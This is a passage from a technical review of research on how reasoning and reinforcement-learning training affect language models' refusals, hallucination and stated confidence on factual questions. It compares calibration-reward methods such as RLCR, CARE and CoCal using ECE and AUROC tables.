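| Word probabilities | after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated | before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated | after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell for both word probabilities and stated confidence because accuracy rose by about 11 points. Adding accuracy to ECE suggests that average stated confidence rose from about 0.90 to 0.95. The researchers' claim that calibration got worse is based on a score that counts only overconfident bins. That score rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for word probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. Studies can therefore reach different conclusions about whether reinforcement learning helps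 calibration simply because they measure confidence differently.

Qwen3-8B's ranking got worse on both measures, and its stated confidence ended up barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. In contrast, ranking on AIME improved greatly from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to Skywork-OR1-32B. Those models reasoned at length and Qwen3-8B didn't, which may explain the difference. The Qwen3-8B run also had no penalty for drifting from the original model, so its responses may have become unusually uniform.

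A correctness-only reward allows a model to put all its probability on one right response but doesn't require it to. The researchers argue that the reward makes overconfidence inevitable because the model can maximize it this way, but their full proof shows that spreading the probability over several right responses earns just as much.

The training algorithm could be responsible instead. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of random outcomes and found that GRPO made them highly overconfident because it divides scores by their standard deviation. PPO and another algorithm left them well calibrated. This effect may account for some of Qwen3-8B's rise in confidence, but it can't explain the drop in refusals in the study by Shi and colleagues, who used PPO.

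### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, propose that the effect on factual questions depends on which stages of training a model has been through. They grouped reasoning models by whether developers had fine-tuned them on reasoning traces, trained them with reinforcement learning, or done both in sequence. They then compared each model's accuracy with that of a non-reasoning counterpart:

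| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA, without → with reasoning | TriviaQA, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Both | Qwen3-32B | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Both | GLM-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| Both | GLM-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
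| Reinforcement learning | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| Fine-tuning | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Fine-tuning | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Fine-tuning | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
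| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

All four models with both kinds of training improved on both tests, while all eight of the others got worse on at least one. But Yao and colleagues compared existing models rather than training their own, so the models also differed in other ways. Three of the four that improved were compared with an instruct model, whereas nearly all the others were compared with a base model. GLM-Z1-32B is a useful exception, since it improved even when compared with a base model. Both 7B models were trained with reinforcement learning alone.

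The study equates hallucination with lower accuracy and doesn't separate wrong answers from refusals, so it is only indirect evidence about guessing. Some of the lost accuracy came from responses that broke down. The study found that 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong TriviaQA responses were stuck repeating a flawed line of thought, and in 4.3% the final answer didn't match the reasoning. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of these correctly, they account for at most about 12 points of its 20-point drop in accuracy.

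Yao and colleagues also used the agreement among ten responses to the same TriviaQA question as a measure of confidence. ECE fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-Z1-32B, but rose by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero, 0.073 for Qwen3-14B and 0.015 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. If DeepMath-Zero's majority answers were about as accurate as its single ones, its ECE of 0.156 and accuracy of 34% imply that its responses agreed about half the time at most, so it was not consistently repeating the same wrong answers.

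Their most relevant claim is that reinforcement learning or fine-tuning alone erases information about uncertainty from a model's internal activations. They trained probes to predict whether an answer would be right, and report that probe accuracy fell from 54.5% to 34.4% for DeepMath-Zero and from 53.9% to 15.5% for MiMo. This evidence is unreliable because nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, which suggests a copying error. The 15.5% figure is also implausible for a probe, since one that always predicted a wrong answer from MiMo would be right about 85% of the time.

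DeepMath-Zero's weights changed far less than those of the other three models examined, yet its TriviaQA accuracy fell by 20 points. GLM-Z1-32B's weights changed the most, and its accuracy rose. Large-scale overwriting of stored facts is therefore unlikely to explain DeepMath-Zero's losses.

### Other explanations for fewer refusals

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B declined far fewer factual questions than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but it started from a base model and may never have learned to decline. That can't be the whole explanation, because refusals also fell in the two instruct models that Shi and colleagues trained. *AbstentionBench* compared two other reasoning models with the instruct models they were built from, and both reasoning models abstained less on every dataset. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also compared reasoning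 models with their instruct versions, and attributed poor abstention to the fine-tuning for reasoning.

Further training may weaken a model's learned tendency to refuse, whatever the reward. The Tülu results fit this explanation as well as they fit the idea that the reward encourages guessing. One of the reasoning models in *AbstentionBench*, s1.1, was fine-tuned on reasoning traces, so refusals can fall without a correctness-only reward. Imitating responses that nearly always reach an answer may be enough. Training on the same math problems with random rewards would help separate the two explanations.

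Models still seem able to recognize a bad question after this training. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models could detect that questions were unanswerable but answered them anyway. In *AbstentionBench*, models expressed more uncertainty in their reasoning traces than in their final answers, and a prompt describing when to abstain made them abstain more. Prompting was much less effective at stopping a model from inventing tools. When Yin and colleagues told their tool-trained model not to use tools it hadn't been given, its hallucination rate with no tools available fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%.

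Formatting habits don't explain the drop well either. Math training teaches models to put a final answer in a box, but Shi and colleagues allowed "I don't know" in the box. They counted a refusal only if it had exactly this form, so they may have missed some refusals in ordinary prose. The untrained models had less practice with the format, so more of their refusals would probably be missed, making the drop look smaller than it was. *AbstentionBench* used a language model to recognize refusals in any wording and still found that reasoning models abstained less.

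*AbstentionBench* found almost no difference in average abstention between Llama models with 8B, 70B and 405B parameters. Yin and colleagues found that reasoning versions hallucinated tools more often than instruct versions at every size they tested, from 4B to about a trillion parameters. With no tools available, the rate rose from 3.4% in the instruct version of Qwen3-4B to 29.4% in the reasoning version, but only from 3.7% to 6.1% for Qwen3-235B and from 1.0% to 4.4% for Kimi K2, the largest model. Reasoning training may therefore reduce caution less in larger models, although these models also differ in how their developers trained them.

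### Adding unanswerable problems

Shi and colleagues were able to reverse most of the loss by changing the training problems. They replaced 10% of the math problems with versions that lacked necessary information, and rewarded the models for answering "I don't know" to those. These are the refusal rates after each kind of training:

| Model | Unanswerable math, ordinary → mixed | SelfAware, ordinary → mixed |
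|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |

Accuracy on answerable math problems fell modestly. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped from 90% to 85% on GSM8K. The instruct models learned to refuse faster than Qwen2.5-7B, often within 50 training steps rather than 100 to 150. This may mean that ordinary math training suppresses a tendency to refuse without erasing it.

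All four models learned to refuse from math problems alone, yet they also refused more of the unanswerable factual questions after training, and the two Qwen2.5-7B models refused nearly all of them. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but their tests can't establish this because all the answerable questions were math. A model that declined every factual question would score 100% on SelfAware, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came close. Testing the models on TriviaQA would show whether they still answer factual questions when they know the answers.

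## Whether confidence trained on math carries over to facts

Several groups have trained models on math to state calibrated confidence, then tested them on answerable factual questions. After this training, models state much lower confidence on facts, which usually brings it closer to their accuracy. In most tests, they also get better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, though one model barely improved on SimpleQA. A model could achieve much of the drop in calibration error just by stating lower confidence on everything.

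### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of its uncertainty and states a confidence c. Its reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. A model that states 30% confidence gets a reward of 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 if the answer is right and −0.09 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09. If it states 90%, the reward is 0.99 or −0.81, for an average of −0.27. In general, if p is the chance of being right and c is the stated confidence, the average reward is 2pc − c², which reaches its maximum of p² when c equals p.

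Because the expected reward, p², grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Some similar rewards lack this property. If the reward were only the squared error, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues tried a calibration-only reward, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers. Adding a logarithmic score to the correctness reward can have the same flaw. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, would average 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score zero.

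### Training on math problems

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 15,000 problems from the Big-Math collection. They rewarded one version only for correctness and asked it to state its confidence only at test time. They also tried to predict whether that version's answers were correct using two separate 7B classifiers, a probe, and the probabilities of its answer tokens. The other two versions were trained with RLCR, one of them after a warm-up on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1.

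The math results below average three sets, and the results outside math average five:

| Training or method | Math accuracy | Math ECE | Math AUROC | Outside accuracy | Outside ECE | Outside AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| + classifier (log loss) | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
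| + classifier (squared error) | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| + probe | 72.9% | 0.13 | 0.65 | 52.5% | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| + answer probability | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.52 | 52.5% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 |

Correctness-only training lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on math just by raising accuracy. Accuracy plus ECE went from 0.95 to 0.99, so the model's confidence rose slightly. Its ranking of answers fell below chance. Outside math, accuracy rose less and calibration got worse.

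RLCR improved both ECE and AUROC, on math and outside it. Part of its advantage could come from the uncertainty analysis, which the correctness-only model didn't write. Damani and colleagues checked this with models they had trained on another dataset, HotpotQA. Prompting the correctness-only model to write the analysis cut its average ECE on other tests from 0.46 to 0.39. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.21 with the analysis and 0.26 without it, so the reward mattered more than the prompt.

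The classifiers ranked math answers better than RLCR did but were worse outside math. How well a method ranks math answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will transfer.

Outside math, the warm-up model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field, a habit it had picked up from math. A one-line warning in the prompt raised accuracy from 43.8% to 49.8%, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Some of the model's better confidence ranking may therefore have come from giving these obvious mistakes low confidence.

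### Separate results for SimpleQA and TriviaQA

The average outside math mixes recall with other skills. GPQA tests graduate-level science, CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning with multiple-choice questions, and HotpotQA supplies Wikipedia paragraphs that contain the answer. Only SimpleQA and TriviaQA mainly test recall. The results for each set, from Damani and colleagues, compare the untrained model with the one trained on math with RLCR. The table also gives the possible range of the trained model's average confidence, which can't differ from its accuracy by more than the ECE:

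| Test | Accuracy after | ECE, before → after | Average confidence after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.0% | 0.81 → 0.54 | 0.42–0.66 | 0.50 → 0.52 |
| GPQA | 43.3% | 0.51 → 0.10 | 0.33–0.53 | 0.49 → 0.57 |
| HotpotQA | 48.3% | 0.53 → 0.18 | 0.30–0.66 | 0.54 → 0.61 |
| TriviaQA | 61.0% | 0.37 → 0.10 | 0.51–0.71 | 0.51 → 0.67 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.1% | 0.00 → 0.34 | 0.56–0.76 | 0.62 → 0.62 |

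ECE fell on both recall tests, but the model's confidence seems to have depended very little on how much it knew. On SimpleQA, where it got 12% right, it was probably overconfident at nearly every confidence level, which would put its average confidence near 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, where it got 90% right, it was probably underconfident at nearly every level, which would put the average near 0.56. If so, it was more confident on SimpleQA even though it did much worse there.

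If a model had the same accuracies but stated 65% confidence for every answer, its average ECE on these five tests would be 0.24, slightly better than RLCR's 0.25. So the fall in ECE outside math is not evidence that the model learned to judge what it knows.

The ranking on TriviaQA is better evidence. AUROC rose by 0.16, compared with 0.11 on math, and a constant confidence can't produce such a gain. But the base model's confidence was close to useless for ranking. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a larger model, had an AUROC of 0.77 on TriviaQA without any calibration training.

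On SimpleQA, the change in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.52 is within the margin of error. Lenient grading may have hidden some of the gain. This 7B model's accuracy of 12% to 15% is oddly high, since Zeng and colleagues measured 5% on the same test for a 32B model from the same family. If half of the answers graded right were wrong, a true AUROC of 0.60 would be measured as about 0.55. But with the same grading, the warm-up model reached 0.60 on SimpleQA and 0.72 on TriviaQA.

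A classifier can have a low ECE even when its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. The classifier trained with squared error had an ECE of only 0.11 on SimpleQA, but its AUROC was 0.49, about the same as chance. It had learned to give low scores outside math, which matched the low accuracy on SimpleQA but led to an ECE of 0.45 on CommonsenseQA.

#### Training on questions with missing evidence

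Damani and colleagues also trained the same base model with RLCR on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of them. The model therefore often had to detect that the evidence was insufficient to answer. This training transferred better to recall than training on math did, with an AUROC of 0.60 on SimpleQA and 0.73 on TriviaQA. ECE was 0.34 on SimpleQA and 0.06 on TriviaQA.

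The HotpotQA-trained model's confidence separated correct from incorrect math answers better than the math-trained model's did, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.63 on GSM8K and 0.72 against 0.67 on MATH-500. HotpotQA's closeness to factual recall does not explain this advantage on math, so training on a mixture of answerable and nearly unanswerable questions may matter more than the subject.

One SimpleQA question asked who received the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018. The correctness-only model gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, but with 25% confidence. Its analysis noted that the person wasn't well known in oceanography, a kind of check that algebra gives little chance to practise.

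### A 4B model's results on SimpleQA

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, found a much larger gain on SimpleQA. The researchers, mostly at ByteDance, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct only on math, using about 17,000 problems.

The researchers first tried a proposal by Kalai and colleagues to state a confidence threshold in each question and base the penalty for wrong answers on it. This failed, because the model's refusal rate barely changed with the threshold and it declined to answer too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. They then had the model state its confidence instead, and averaged the reward over all possible thresholds.

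In their rescaled version of the penalty, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention 2t − 1, where t is the threshold. A model with confidence c counts as answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above it. The average reward for a right answer is then

$$\int_0^c 1\,dt + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2c - c^2$$

The reward for a wrong answer is −c². These rewards are the same as RLCR's, so the two studies tested the same idea with different models, data and training algorithms.

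The results on SimpleQA use a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on bins:

| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| After calibration training on math | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 |
| Grok-4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | 29.9% | 0.318 | 0.748 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 30.8% | 0.200 | 0.783 |
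| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |

Wu and colleagues describe the trained model's calibration error as on par with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. The comparison is fair for Gemini, but Grok-4's error was a third lower than the trained model's. They also conclude that the model learned a transferable "meta-skill" independent of factual knowledge.

The rise in AUROC rules out that the model just lowered its confidence on every question. But it could still have learned to lower its confidence on questions that look hard. Suppose a model gets 10% right on half of the questions, such as those asking for a country, and 1.6% right on the other half, such as those asking for an exact date. Its overall accuracy is 5.8%, as in the study. If it states one confidence for the easier questions and a lower one for the harder ones, its AUROC is 0.69. That nearly matches the study's result, even though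 the model wouldn't be using any information about which particular answers it remembered.

Comparing right and wrong answers to equally hard questions would separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues did this for other models, but Wu and colleagues didn't do it on SimpleQA. They also didn't test the stated confidence of a model trained only for correctness on that benchmark. On the 2024 AIME problems, correctness-only training raised AUROC from 0.787 to 0.877, and the calibration reward brought it to 0.955. Some of the gain on SimpleQA may therefore come from training on math in general.

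The trained model's confidence was also still far too high to be useful on SimpleQA. Wu and colleagues measured how often a model would either give a right answer or withhold a wrong one if it declined whenever its confidence was below 50%. The trained model scored 54.0%, up from 14.2%, but it would have scored 94.2% by declining every question. These figures imply that at most 11% of the answers it gave with at least 50% confidence were right.

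The claim of a shared skill gets some support from the critic, a second network that the PPO algorithm trains to predict whether a response will earn the reward. A critic trained only on math ranked SimpleQA answers with an AUROC of 0.734, higher than that of the stated confidence. Wu and colleagues judge that the critic transferred less well than the stated confidence, and its smoothed ECE was worse, at 0.665. But the comparison isn't exact, because the critic scored a different model's answers, only 3.1% of which were right.

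### Complicated questions and obscure facts

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, provide a more detailed test. They trained Qwen3-8B, with long reasoning switched off, on about 40,000 math problems and tested it on five sets of factual questions. Because they report average confidence directly, their results show which questions made the model less confident. These are the results for their RLCR model and the model before training:

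| Test | Accuracy after | Average confidence, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | 56.1% | 0.983 → 0.898 | 0.608 → 0.601 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 33.8% | 0.947 → 0.603 | 0.632 → 0.677 |
| SQuAD | 30.6% | 0.923 → 0.570 | 0.647 → 0.741 |
| PopQA | 22.2% | 0.953 → 0.702 | 0.543 → 0.662 |
| MuSiQue | 13.4% | 0.849 → 0.323 | 0.468 → 0.649 |

The model's confidence adapted to the test much more than Qwen2.5-7B's seems to have. It fell by 53 points on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, but by only 9 on WebQuestions, whose questions are mostly simple.

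PopQA is the exception. Its questions are simply worded, but many are about obscure people and things. The model was right less often on PopQA than on SQuAD or ComplexWebQuestions, yet its confidence was 10 to 13 points higher. It may have learned from math to recognize complicated questions, which helps little when a simple question asks about something it doesn't remember. Within PopQA, its confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones somewhat, with an AUROC of 0.662.

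The study also included a model trained with a reward for correctness only. Across the five sets, its average AUROC was 0.612, compared with 0.580 before training and 0.666 with RLCR. About a third of RLCR's improvement in ranking therefore came without a calibration reward. ECE was 0.612 with the correctness-only reward and 0.354 with RLCR, so the lower confidence came almost entirely from the calibration reward.

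Stated confidence reflected only part of the available information. Ni and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from the correctness-only model and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed, which gave an AUROC of 0.739 on facts. The average probability of the words in a response gave 0.717. Both measures were very overconfident, but even without any confidence training, they ranked answers better than the RLCR model's stated confidence did.

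#### A separate predictor

Ni and colleagues mainly wanted to test CoCal, a small neural network that reads a model's activations and predicts whether its response is right. They trained it on responses Qwen3-8B produced during correctness-only training on math. This is close to the direct test that earlier probe studies lacked, although the model wrote its solutions without long reasoning.

Trained only on math, CoCal had an average AUROC of 0.725 and an ECE of 0.104 on facts, compared with 0.884 and 0.103 on math. So the activations contain a signal that carries over to facts, but it is substantially weaker there. The low ECE on facts is partly due to the choice of tests. CoCal's average prediction was 0.35 on SQuAD and only 0.44 on WebQuestions, the easier set, while accuracy was 32% and 57%.

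Ni and colleagues trained an identical network only on responses from the finished model, instead of responses from throughout that model's training. It did nearly as well on math, with an AUROC of 0.876, but reached only 0.651 on facts. The responses from throughout training included more mistakes, and that variety may have helped the original network transfer to facts.

Another version was given only the question, without the model's response. Its AUROC on facts was 0.650, almost as high as the RLCR model's 0.666. CoCal's higher score suggests that the response adds useful information, but the versions also had different training targets, which could explain some or all of the difference.

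CoCal doesn't change the model's stated confidence. A developer could show CoCal's prediction to users, but the result doesn't mean that the model itself has learned to produce better-calibrated confidence statements.

### Lower confidence without better ranking

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, made a simple change that removed RLCR's advantage in ECE outside math. They took the math-trained models that Damani and colleagues had released and rescaled their stated confidence with the formula

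$$c' = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \text{logit}(c) + b\bigr), \qquad a > 0$$

Here logit turns a probability into log odds and σ turns the result back into a probability. The researchers chose a and b using 1,000 math problems and no factual questions. Fitting these two numbers brought the correctness-only model's average ECE outside math to 0.257, the same as the RLCR model's after an entire training run with a calibration reward.

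RLCR kept its advantage in ranking, which rescaling doesn't affect, with an AUROC of 0.615 against 0.516. Rodriguez and Rohrbach's own method, CARE, reached 0.673, with an ECE of 0.221 after rescaling. CARE compares confidence across questions. It finds the threshold above which, for example, at most 5% of a batch of answers are wrong, then rewards right answers for being above the threshold and wrong ones for being below it.

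The model could answer 15.9% of the questions outside math with CARE, compared with 4.9% with RLCR, while keeping its error rate at 5% or less. These percentages are averages over the same five tests as before. A single test could add up to 20 points to the average, so the gain might come mostly from CommonsenseQA, where the model is usually right. In that case, it would be weak evidence about recall.

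*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* gives an even clearer example of confidence falling without better ranking. Its method, CalibSFT, fine-tunes a model on its own math responses with new confidence figures. Each figure is the average of the model's success rate on the problem and the result of that attempt, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, its right answers get 60% and its wrong ones 10%. Each figure appears equally often in the training examples, so the model practises stating low confidence as often as high.

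This fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 on eight tests outside math, five of which mainly test factual knowledge. But AUROC got worse, falling from 0.657 to 0.612.

Adding RLCR after the fine-tuning warm-up raised AUROC to 0.713 and lowered ECE to 0.182, while RLCR alone gave 0.694 and 0.312. The warm-up therefore mostly improved the level of confidence. The same was true in a separate test with Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, on NQOpen, a set of factual questions from Google searches. The warm-up cut ECE from 0.383 to 0.228 in that test but left AUROC at 0.77.

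#### When the reward fails to change confidence

A calibration reward can also fail on the problems used in training. In the same study, RLCR without the warm-up lowered ECE on math, but AUROC didn't rise during training. The model kept choosing among a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard math set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

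This happens because reinforcement learning can strengthen only outputs that the model produces during training. The study proves that the push towards or away from a confidence figure is at most proportional to how often the model gives that figure. If the model gives 30% in one response out of a hundred, the push on that figure is at most a hundredth of the difference between the best and worst average rewards. Qwen3-8B rarely gives low confidence before training, so it gets little training on the low figures it would need for obscure facts.

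### Comparing the experiments

The table compares the untrained model's stated confidence with the result after calibration training on math. CARE has no comparable figures for an untrained model, so its row uses the correctness-only model as the baseline, and both of its ECE figures are from after rescaling.

| Method and model | Math training data | Test | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math, 15,000 problems | SimpleQA | 0.81 → 0.54 | 0.50 → 0.52 |
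| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math, 15,000 problems | TriviaQA | 0.37 → 0.10 | 0.51 → 0.67 |
| Warm-up and RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math, 15,000 problems | SimpleQA | 0.81 → 0.40 | 0.50 → 0.60 |
| Warm-up and RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math, 15,000 problems | TriviaQA | 0.37 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.72 |
| RLCR's reward with PPO, Qwen3-4B | DAPO-Math, 17,000 problems | SimpleQA | 0.821 → 0.459 | 0.561 → 0.704 |
| RLCR, Qwen3-8B | DeepScaleR, 40,000 problems | PopQA | 0.732 → 0.497 | 0.543 → 0.662 |
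| RLCR, Qwen3-8B | DeepScaleR, 40,000 problems | five factual sets | 0.638 → 0.354 | 0.580 → 0.666 |
| CoCal, Qwen3-8B | DeepScaleR, 40,000 problems | five factual sets | 0.638 → 0.104 | 0.580 → 0.725 |
| CARE, Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | five mixed sets | 0.257 → 0.221 | 0.516 → 0.673 |
| CalibSFT and RLCR, Qwen3-8B | DeepScaleR, 40,000 problems | eight mixed sets | 0.469 → 0.182 | 0.657 → 0.713 |

AUROC rose in every row, so some improvement in ranking seems to transfer. The gain is usually smaller on facts than on math. For example, RLCR raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC by 0.23 on five math sets and by 0.09 on the five factual ones. TriviaQA, one of the easier factual tests, is an exception.

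The two SimpleQA results for RLCR's reward without a warm-up differ too much to support a firm conclusion about obscure facts. Qwen3-4B had already been instruction-tuned while Qwen2.5-7B was a base model, and the training algorithms, problems and graders also differed. Testing both models with the same grader would be an easy way to help show how much of the gap comes from grading.

Most of these models have 4 to 8 billion parameters and recall few obscure facts. Before training, their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, so they had plenty of room to improve. Larger models may gain less. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 already ranked their SimpleQA answers by confidence better than any of the small models did after training, though their developers haven't disclosed how they trained these two models to state confidence.

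In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model, the largest in these experiments, to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. They scored the first against the model's success rate on the question and the second against whether that particular answer was right. With math as the training domain, their method had the lowest ECE and Brier score of those compared on TriviaQA, and was competitive on SimpleQA. These results compare ways of training confidence, so they don't show how much training on math improved the model. But with both confidences for each factual question, researchers could directly measure how much reasoning adds to a model's judgement of what it remembers.
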